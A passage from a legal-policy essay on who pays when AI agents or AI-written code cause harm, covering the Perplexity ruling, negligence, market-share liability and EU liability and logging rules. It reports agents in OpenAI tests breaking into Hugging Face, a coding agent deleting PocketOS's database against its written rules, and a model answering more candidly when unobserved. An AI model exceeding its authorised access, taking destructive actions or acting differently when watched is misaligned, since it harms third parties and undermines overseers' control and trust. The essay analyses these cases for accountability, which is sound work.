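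Crane also published a "confession" in which the agent listed the rules it had broken. The confession helps show that the agent had been given rules, if it matches the stored instructions, but it is weak evidence of why the agent broke them. When a model is asked why it did something, it generates new text, which may not describe what led to the act. Anthropic found that one of its models gave inconsistent answers about its own conduct, and was more likely to acknowledge possible harm when told that no outside observer would see the answer. The company also regretted its earlier use of Claude's statements to make claims about what Claude had believed.

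The more useful evidence is about what people and companies decided beforehand. In the table, the access provider is whoever supplied the systems or connections the agent acted through.

| Incident | Operator | Developer | Access provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's tests | OpenAI reduced the safeguards and resumed testing after warnings | OpenAI trained the models in ways that sometimes rewarded forbidden shortcuts | OpenAI connected the test environment to an internal service that could reach the internet |
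| Anthropic's tests | Anthropic told the models there was no internet access and set no limits on where they could search | Anthropic ran the models without the safeguards in its released products | Irregular built the environment, and neither company checked the connection carefully enough |
| PocketOS | PocketOS kept a powerful token where the agent could find it | Cursor and Anthropic supplied an agent that could act against its written rules | Railway let software delete a volume immediately and made powerful tokens easy to create |

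Railway has a reasonable excuse for its old design, because customers' scripts had long relied on immediate deletion. But an agent, unlike a script, may run commands that no person wrote. Crane says Railway was promoting a service for connecting AI agents the day before the incident. A company that invites agents to use its systems has more reason to guard against their mistakes, particularly when a 48-hour delay would protect every customer. PocketOS also bears some responsibility, because it relied on backups that, according to Railway's documentation, would be deleted with the volume.

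### Amazon v. Perplexity

American judges have begun to consider to whom an AI agent's actions should be attributed. FindLaw's *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* reproduces an August 2026 opinion from the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, about an AI assistant in Perplexity's web browser that users can tell to find products on Amazon. Amazon had told Perplexity to keep its AI products off Amazon's site, and sued when the assistant used the site anyway. A lower court ordered Perplexity to stop, but the Ninth Circuit overturned the order.

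The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. The judges held that this word refers to a person and that the assistant, however advanced, is a tool. They decided that the user was the person accessing Amazon's computers. Perplexity received screenshots from the user's browser and sent back instructions, but its servers never communicated directly with Amazon's.

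The court left open whether a company might control an agent so closely that the company, rather than the user, accesses the computer. It also left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort for what the assistant does. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) says the challenging part is working out which person is responsible. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), a law firm's commentary, suggests that the result might differ if an agent contacted another company's servers without going through the user's device.

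That would make the answer depend heavily on which computer sends the agent's requests. If Perplexity sent the same requests from its own servers instead of the user's computer, a court might decide that Perplexity was the one accessing Amazon, even though the user had asked for the same thing and the same model had chosen the same steps. This is a poor guide to who should pay when an agent causes harm, though it may be sensible for a law about accessing computers.

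The Ninth Circuit judges worried that Amazon's interpretation could expose ordinary people to prosecution for using the assistant, but said Amazon could still restrict its customers through its terms of service. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, welcomes the decision as a careful one. In comments published with the article, Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, asks whether Amazon could now sue the users. He also expects courts to examine how much help a developer gives, but expects no clear line at which the developer becomes the legal actor.

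In that case, the assistant was doing roughly what the user wanted, whereas OpenAI's agents were not, and no outside customer had started them. If any "person" accessed Hugging Face's computers within the meaning of the hacking law, the obvious candidate is OpenAI itself, since a company counts as a person. A prosecutor would still have to prove intent.

### Why criminal charges are unlikely

According to a news report on Stockopedia, one of the judges at a hearing in the Amazon case asked, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?" Even if it did, nobody can prosecute the agent, so the intent has to belong to a person or company. Techdirt reports a general consensus that the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents are unlikely to count as hacking offences, partly because no human decided to break in.

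Some people have compared them with the Morris worm, a program that spread out of control across the early internet in 1988. Its author, Robert Morris, had not meant to cause so much damage, but a court convicted him under the same law. An appeals court upheld the conviction because prosecutors had to prove only that he intended the unauthorised access, not the damage. However, Morris had released a program designed to enter other people's computers, whereas OpenAI wanted its models to attack only the targets in its test.

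A prosecutor might do better by showing that someone knew an agent was almost certain to break into another company and ran it anyway. The published accounts don't show this. Different people at OpenAI also knew different things. One team had seen the agents' messages and unauthorised internet access in May, but the leaders of the July repair did not understand the danger. Courts also resolve real ambiguities in criminal laws in the defendant's favour, as the Ninth Circuit did in the Amazon case. Alabama's attorney general has sent OpenAI a subpoena as part of an investigation, according to Axios.

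### Negligence and the harm that remains

Negligence is a better fit because a claimant doesn't have to prove that anyone wanted the harm. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed the test for reasonable care as a formula. A person is careless if they skip a precaution when

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm without it, and L is the size of the loss.

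Suppose PocketOS could have replaced the powerful token with a narrower one for $100 in staff time. If an agent had a one in 1,000 chance of misusing the token and causing a $500,000 loss, the expected loss was $500, more than the cost of replacing the token, so keeping it was careless. Now suppose PocketOS replaces the token and the chance of a similar loss falls to one in 10,000, which makes the expected loss $50. If the only way to remove that risk is to pay someone $60,000 to watch the agent, leaving it unwatched is reasonable. If the agent then deletes the data, PocketOS has not been negligent, and the rental businesses may have to bear a $500,000 loss.

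In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne asks whether negligence law is adequate if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk to third parties. It probably isn't adequate for victims of the second kind of deletion. The draft SAFE AI Act would help some of them by making developers liable for their models' unintended actions. Negligence law is more useful for the incidents that have happened, since OpenAI, Anthropic, PocketOS and Railway could all have taken fairly cheap precautions.

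Even then, the parties are likely to dispute whether the harm was foreseeable. Almost anything an agent does is unforeseeable if it is described in detail. Nobody at OpenAI could have predicted that hundreds of agents would attack Hugging Face to learn about a scorer. But the harm was much easier to foresee in general terms, because a model told to break into computers may break into the wrong ones. Courts usually ask whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable, which favours the victim. Anthropic had also reported milder forms of the same reckless behaviour in earlier models, although its pre-release tests had not revealed how severe the problem was.

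Victims also need evidence that the defendants hold. Forlini notes that OpenAI didn't publish the prompt it gave the agents, which might show whether it told them to stay within certain limits. Weinstock expects the problem to grow as one agent divides a task among thousands of others, until no human can easily reconstruct how they reached the result. A victim may also share the blame. The agents used Hugging Face login details that someone had left exposed online, as well as flaws in the company's software, so OpenAI could ask a court to reduce any damages.

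### "The AI did it"

In a California lawsuit over the PocketOS deletion, AB 316 would stop PocketOS, Cursor and Anthropic from using the agent's autonomy as a defence. The law might not apply to Railway, which hosted the data but didn't develop, modify or use the agent.

All four could still argue that they did not cause the loss, that they could not have foreseen it, or that someone else was more at fault. The foreseeability argument can bring back much of what the statute excludes. OpenAI could not tell a jury that it owes nothing because its agents acted by themselves, but it could use the same facts to argue that no reasonable company would have expected them to escape. A judge would have to allow evidence of what OpenAI could have anticipated while stopping its lawyers from using the lack of human direction as an excuse. The foreseeability argument should weaken with each incident, because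 a developer that runs a similar test now can hardly call an escape unforeseeable.

AB 316 also lets defendants argue that another "person or entity" was at fault. An AI system is probably neither, so a defendant who wants to reduce its share of the fault would have to blame another company or person instead of the agent.

Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, also rejects the idea that agents are independent actors. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in September he promised to keep resisting "this anthropomorphizing of these tools". Ferguson said that when companies had claimed a system was out of human control, records later showed that it had followed someone's instructions. That describes Anthropic's tests better than OpenAI's or the PocketOS deletion. Anthropic had told its models to attack a target without saying which systems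 were off limits, whereas the agent at PocketOS broke a written rule. But Ferguson can hold companies responsible without this claim, because they also decide what an agent can reach.

His remarks are not law, and his record suggests he would not blame developers for everything. In 2024 he opposed the agency's case against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake reviews, because he thought a company should answer for its customers' misuse only if it knew or had reason to know of it. The same day, he supported a case against DoNotPay for deceiving customers about what its AI could do. On that approach, a developer whose agent deletes a database would face the most legal risk if it had advertised protection against this while knowing the protection often failed.

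## Liability rules for cases in which authorship cannot be proved

A victim who can't prove where a fault came from usually recovers nothing. Whoever caused the fault then has less reason to prevent another. Courts and legislators can address this in several ways, but each risks making someone pay for a harm they didn't cause.

### How weak proof discourages precautions

Suppose a firm that releases AI-written code has a 2 per cent chance each year of causing a $1,000,000 harm, so the expected harm is $20,000 a year. A review costing $6,000 a year would halve that chance and reduce the expected harm to $10,000 a year.

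If the firm always has to pay for the harm, the review saves it $10,000 a year in expected damages and costs $6,000, so the firm pays for the review. If victims can prove the source of the harm only half the time, the firm expects to pay $10,000 a year in damages without the review and $5,000 with it. The review now saves less than it costs, so the firm skips it. Skipping it saves the firm $1,000 a year but raises the expected harm to other people by $10,000 a year.

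The firm will pay for this review only if victims can prove the source more than 60 per cent of the time. A $4,000 review would still be worth paying for if they could prove it 50 per cent of the time, so when proof is difficult, firms mainly skip the more expensive precautions.

One remedy is to double the damages whenever a victim proves the source. The firm's expected payments would then be the same as if it always paid. But half the victims would receive twice their loss and the other half would receive nothing, and a small firm might go bankrupt before paying $2,000,000.

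### Joint and several liability

Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the whole loss from any one responsible party, which can then claim contributions from the others. Suppose, as before, that a court assigns 60% of a $10,000 loss to the model, 30% to the programmer and 10% to the university. If the developer is liable for the model's share, the student can collect all $10,000 from the university, which can then seek $6,000 from the developer and $3,000 from the programmer.

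Under joint and several liability, the student no longer has to wait while the defendants argue over percentages. The university and the developer have that argument in a later lawsuit, where both have lawyers and probably some records. But the student still has to show that the university is liable for something, because the rule helps with dividing a loss and doesn't help with finding out who caused it.

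Under joint and several liability, the cost falls on whichever defendant has money. If the programmer is broke and the university can't prove that the model wrote the faulty line, the university pays the full $10,000 even though it bears only a tenth of the fault. A contract may also keep it from recovering the money from the developer, for example by limiting the developer's liability to $100. Many American states have restricted the rule for such reasons, for instance by letting a defendant with a small share of the fault pay only that share.

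### Two hunters and one injury

In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two quail hunters carelessly fired their shotguns toward a companion, and a pellet hit him in the eye. Both had used the same size of shot, so nobody could tell whose pellet it was. Each hunter was only 50 per cent likely to have fired it, which is not enough under the civil standard of proof. The California Supreme Court required each hunter to prove that he had not caused the injury and held both liable because neither could, an approach lawyers call alternative liability.

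The rule in Summers v. Tice, which requires each careless defendant to prove that he did not cause the harm, does not readily fit a case in which the model, the programmer and a colleague each have a one-in-three chance of having written the division by zero. Both hunters in Summers had been careless, whichever of them fired the pellet, but a colleague who wrote only sound code has done nothing wrong. Courts have also generally expected the victim to sue everyone who might have caused the harm, and the victim cannot sue the model.

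The rule would work better if coding agents from two developers had worked on the enrolment program and both had carelessly skipped the same safety test. The student could sue both developers, and either could avoid liability by producing a log showing that its agent had not written the line.

When two developers split a loss equally because nobody can prove whose agent caused it, one of them pays for harm its agent didn't cause. This may even out over many cases. If each agent causes 50 of 100 failures and each failure costs $10,000, each developer pays $500,000, which equals the harm its own agent did. But if one agent causes 90 of the failures, its developer pays $500,000 for $900,000 of harm, while the developer of the safer agent pays $500,000 for $100,000 of harm.

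### Shares of a market

In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), Judith Sindell blamed her tumour on DES, a drug her mother had taken during pregnancy. Some 200 companies had made DES, and Sindell could not find out which of them had made her mother's pills. The California Supreme Court let her sue companies that together had a substantial share of the market. Each company would owe damages in proportion to its market share unless it proved that it could not have made the pills.

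Market-share liability works well for a drug like DES because every company sold the same formula, so a company with 20 per cent of sales probably caused about 20 per cent of the injuries. AI models differ much more from one another, which makes market share a less reliable measure of the harm each one caused.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the market | 80% | 20% |
| Changes written, out of 1,000,000 | 800,000 | 200,000 |
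| Rate of serious faults | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Serious faults | 80 | 200 |
| Share of all serious faults | 29% | 71% |

Under *Sindell*, model A's developer would pay 80 per cent of the damages even though model A produced 29 per cent of the faults. A court could adjust the shares for each model's fault rate, but experts would have to measure that rate on the versions in use at the time, which the developers may have withdrawn.

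Human programmers make the same mistakes as AI models, but they have no market share. If people wrote a third of the faulty lines and AI developers paid for all of them, the developers would pay 50% more than they should. American courts have seldom applied market-share liability to anything except the drug DES. The best case for applying it to mixed code would be a security flaw that several models are known to produce at similar rates and that people rarely introduce.

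### Shifting the burden of proof

A court can presume that one defendant caused the loss and let that defendant prove otherwise, instead of dividing the loss among everyone who might have caused it. This is most reasonable when the defendant has the records of who wrote what.

In a hypothetical set of 100 claims by students against a developer, the developer's model caused 60 of the failures. If the students have to prove that the model caused their failures, and half of those 60 can do so, 30 recover their losses and 30 with equally good claims get nothing. If the developer has to disprove its involvement, and can do so in 30 of the other 40 cases, all 60 recover, along with 10 students whose failures the model did not cause.

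Ten wrong payments may be better than 30 uncompensated victims, particularly since the developer can reduce the number of wrong payments by keeping better records, while the students can't reduce the number of uncompensated victims. However, the student should first have to show that the university used the developer's model on the program before the fault appeared. Otherwise, anyone harmed by any software could sue any developer, which would then have to prove that it wasn't responsible.

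The burden should also fall on a party that can get the evidence. If a court presumed that the programmer had written the division by zero, the programmer might lose only because the university had deleted the session log.

An adverse inference is a milder measure, in which the court lets the jury assume that a missing record would have hurt the party that failed to keep it. Under Rule 37(e) of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge can allow this inference about lost electronic records only if the party meant to deprive the other side of them. The rule covers only records that the party should have preserved because a lawsuit had begun or was likely.

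That leaves two large gaps. A company can delete its agents' logs every 30 days if nobody has complained by then, or it can keep no logs at all. A stricter rule would close both gaps, but it would also punish a small firm that lost its only copy in a hardware failure. It might also encourage firms to store every private conversation between their staff and a model.

### The European Union's product liability rules

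The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, combines joint and several liability with access to evidence and presumptions. It treats software as a product, except free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Manufacturers are strictly liable for defective products, which are those that lack the safety that the law requires or that people have a right to expect.

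Suppose a company uses a coding model to write software for a drug pump, and a programmer approves the code without reading it. The program divides by zero, and the pump stops during treatment and injures a patient. The patient can claim compensation from the pump's manufacturer, which is liable whether the programmer or the model wrote the faulty line.

The patient still has to prove the defect, the damage and the connection between them, but the directive makes this easier. If the patient has enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence it holds, such as test results or session logs. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets. It can also require the manufacturer to present the evidence in an easily understandable form, which matters if the evidence is a 17,000-line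 log of an agent's activity.

The court must presume that the pump was defective in any of these situations:

- the manufacturer does not disclose the relevant evidence
- the patient shows that the pump broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage
- the patient shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use or in ordinary circumstances

A pump that suddenly stops would probably count as an obvious malfunction. Once the patient has established a defect, the court also presumes that the defect caused the damage if defects of that kind typically cause such damage.

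Another presumption helps when the fault is less obvious. For example, an AI model that sets the pump's dose might give one patient slightly too much for reasons that would take experts months to work out. If the patient faces "excessive difficulties" in proving the defect or its effect, for instance because the technology is so complex, the patient needs to show only that the defect or the causal link is likely. The articles do not define "excessive" or "likely", so courts will have to decide how much this helps. The manufacturer can try to rebut each of these presumptions.

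The manufacturer can also escape liability by proving a defence. The table gives the defences most relevant to mixed code.

| What the defendant must prove | How this might apply |
|---|---|
| The defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale | Fails if the defect came from software or an update under the manufacturer's control |
| Nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time | Hopeless for a division by zero, but more plausible for a new kind of failure in an AI model inside the pump |
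| The defect resulted from following legal requirements | A regulation required the behaviour that injured the patient |
| For the maker of a component, the defect came from the product's design or the manufacturer's instructions | The pump's manufacturer told a software supplier to leave out a safety check |
| For a firm that substantially modified the product, the defect was in a part the modification did not affect | A firm rewrote the pump's alarm system, but the fault was in the dosing code |

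If an AI diagnostic tool misreads a scan and a tired doctor accepts the result, the tool's manufacturer still owes the patient compensation for the full loss. The manufacturer cannot reduce the damages by blaming someone else, which is a useful protection against the moral crumple zone. The patient's own carelessness can still reduce the damages.

When several companies are liable, the patient can collect the whole loss from any of them, and the one that pays can pursue the others under national law. No contract can limit a company's liability to the patient, but one can affect claims between the companies. For instance, a manufacturer that builds a small firm's software into its product may have agreed not to reclaim damages from that firm.

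The patient might also sue the developer of the coding model, because a coding tool is itself a software product. This claim would be harder, because the patient would have to persuade the court that the model wrote the line and that a tool that sometimes makes such mistakes is less safe than people have a right to expect. The developer would reply that people expect a programmer to check the code. Authorship therefore matters much more in this claim than in one against the pump's manufacturer.

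### Losses the directive leaves out

The directive would not help most of the victims discussed so far. Only natural persons (humans, not companies) can claim for their own damage. The damage must be death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used exclusively for work, or the loss of data not used for work. A student who loses $10,000 because an enrolment program crashed has suffered none of these, and neither have the car rental businesses that lost their bookings when an agent deleted PocketOS's database.

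The gap is likely to matter more as people let AI agents handle their money. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan leaves customers to bear the losses of its AI agent. Under the directive, a company that sells an agent under its own brand would be liable without fault for harm to people, but not for their financial losses. To recover those, customers would have to rely on contract, negligence or another national law, and might still have to prove who or what made the mistake.

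A university that writes its own enrolment program can count as a manufacturer, because the directive's definition includes anyone who develops a product for their own use. But a public university could argue that it did not put the program into service as part of a commercial activity. Even if that argument failed, the student could claim only for the kinds of damage the directive covers.

### National laws and a withdrawn proposal

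The directive covers products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. In May, the EU corrected this date from 9 December. Older products remain under the 1985 directive, so courts may apply both sets of rules for years.

A directive takes effect mainly through national laws, which member states had to pass by 9 December. *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a survey by the law firm Reed Smith, found in August that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so. Twelve other countries had draft laws, seven had taken early steps, and five had made no known progress.

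Germany has since joined the first group. Its parliament passed a new law in October, according to *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), a press release from the governing coalition. Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, reports that the law covers apps, other software and AI systems from 9 December, and lets consumers claim for lost data. Austria's government had still not put a bill before parliament on 4 December, according to Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*. A patient injured in Austria by a new pump might have trouble using the new rules against the manufacturer, because a directive does not by itself create duties for private companies.

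National laws will also differ. Finland excludes the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect, while Germany keeps it except for genetic engineering. Finland and Sweden have proposed wording that may make it easier for claimants to rely on the presumption that applies when proof is excessively difficult. According to Reed Smith's survey, the directive does not expressly allow this variation, so courts may have to decide whether it is lawful.

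In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive, which it withdrew in 2025. The directive would have made fault-based claims easier by giving victims access to evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presuming that a defendant's fault had caused what the AI system did. Some members of the European Parliament want it back, according to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). In an October 2026 debate, Socialists and Greens called for AI companies to answer for harm as other manufacturers do, while the centre-right MEP Arba Kokalari said the AI Act was enough.

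The AI Act regulates AI systems but does not give victims a general right to damages, so it is a poor substitute for liability rules. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) notes that recent incidents have raised the question of who is responsible for harm during testing. The Product Liability Directive compensates only natural persons, so it would not have helped Hugging Face, a company, after OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. A person harmed in a similar test might also fail to get compensation, because a developer can escape liability by proving that it had neither sold the system nor put it into service.

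### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

Disclosure helps victims only if someone has kept the records. The AI Act will require logs from high-risk AI systems, a category based mainly on what a system is for. The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, gives as examples systems that may determine access to education, software that sorts CVs, and safety components in robot-assisted surgery.

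The European Commission's *Article 12* requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people notice risks and substantial modifications, and monitor how the system works in use. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in camera footage to a database, the logs must also identify the people who verified a result. The article does not require this for other systems, although the name of whoever checked a recommendation would be valuable evidence in a dispute over a hospital's or recruiter's decision.

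The Act calls the company that supplies an AI system the provider and the organisation that uses it the deployer. A provider is usually a developer, while a deployer may be an operator or an adopter. Providers must retain the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, according to *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke. The European Commission's *Article 26* gives the same minimum for deployers. Other laws, particularly those on personal data, can change the period.

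None of these duties applies yet. The general date for the Act's rules to apply was 2 August 2026, but amendments took effect on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The table gives the new dates from the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

| High-risk system | When the logging duties apply |
|---|---|
| Systems for listed uses, such as education and recruitment | From 2 December 2027 |
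| Systems in products that certain EU safety laws already cover | From 2 August 2028 |
| Systems already in use before the relevant date | Only if their design changes significantly after it |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 |

The European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) attributes the delay partly to missing technical standards. Only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared by the time of the update. The exception for older systems also gives companies a reason to launch before the deadline. For example, an employer could keep using a CV-sorting tool launched in November 2027 without the required logs, as long as nobody changed its design significantly.

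These logs would rarely show who wrote a line of code. A coding model does not become high-risk just because someone uses it to write an enrolment program, so the Act would probably not require anyone to keep its session log. Even if it did, the minimum retention period is six months, and the program failed eight months after the change, so the log could have been deleted by then. Regulators can ask a provider for its logs, but the Act's logging rules do not give the student access to them.

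### Why a firm may prefer not to know

A firm may be better off without a log, because victims can use one to prove that the firm caused a harm. Suppose the firm from the first calculation can log all its agents' work for $1,000 a year. Logging would make the source of every harm clear, whereas without a log victims can prove the firm was the source only half the time.

The firm may also face claims over harms that other people caused. If a missing log counts against the firm, the court presumes that the firm was the source, and these mistaken claims cost it an expected $4,000 a year. If the firm has a log, it can disprove them. The table gives the firm's total expected yearly cost, including damages, the $6,000 review and the log.

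| The firm's choice | Courts ignore a missing log | A missing log counts against the firm |
|---|---|---|
| No log and no review | $10,000 | $24,000 |
| Review without a log | $11,000 | $20,000 |
| Log without a review | $21,000 | $21,000 |
| Log and review | $17,000 | $17,000 |

If courts ignore missing logs, the firm does best with neither a log nor a review. Doing both would cost it $7,000 more. If courts count a missing log against the firm, doing both costs the least. The log then saves more than it costs because the firm can use it to show that it didn't cause a harm. If no one mistakenly blamed the firm, it would still pay for the review but would save $1,000 by not keeping a log.

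The Product Liability Directive only partly removes the incentive not to keep logs. A manufacturer that hides a log risks a presumption of defect, but one that never kept a log can say that it has disclosed everything it has. The injured patient might still benefit from the presumption that applies when proof is excessively difficult. If the AI Act required the log, the patient could also argue that the manufacturer broke a mandatory safety rule, but a court would have to accept that the rule was meant to prevent that kind of injury.

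Legislators could specify which records a firm must keep when an AI agent writes code, and for how long. If a required record were missing, a court could presume the facts that the record would have settled. For example, if the session log were missing, the court could presume that the agent wrote the faulty line. It should not also presume that the programmer failed to read the line, because a session log usually wouldn't show whether the programmer had read it.

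### The three views compared

The remedies affect each view of responsibility differently. The table assumes that nobody can prove who or what wrote the faulty part, and that the law applies a presumption where a view requires one.

| View | Who pays first | What the victim must prove | Who may be wrongly charged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability follows contribution | Any careless party that cannot disprove its part, for the whole loss if liability is joint and several | Each defendant worked on the program and was careless, and the program caused the harm | A careless party whose own part of the work was sound |
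| The adopter answers | The organisation that approved, published or used the work | The defendant adopted the work, and the work caused the harm | An adopter that had no realistic chance of finding the fault |
| The developer answers | The company behind the AI system | The system worked on the program, and the program caused the harm | A developer whose system did not write the fault, or wrote it on instructions the developer never saw |

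Liability by contribution depends most on the remedies for unproved authorship. Under these remedies, a defendant may have to pay because it carelessly lost its records, even if nobody has proved its contribution. This departs from the original idea that people should pay only for the harm they caused.

To sue a developer, the student has to find out which model the university used. The student could learn this through a disclosure order against the university, if the university kept a record.

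The EU directive belongs in more than one row because who pays first depends on what the product is. The adopter of the code pays first for the drug pump because it manufactured the pump, while the developer pays first for an AI diagnostic tool because the tool is the product. In both cases, the victim can sue the company that put its name on the product without proving who or what introduced the fault.

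If the adopter pays first, it must still prove the model's part in the harm to recover money from the developer. Suppose the model causes a series of $10,000 losses to students, and the universities that adopted it can prove its part in only half of them. The developer will pay only half the total, even if it should bear every loss in full. Every student has received full compensation, but the developer has the same reason to skip an expensive precaution as the firm in the first calculation.
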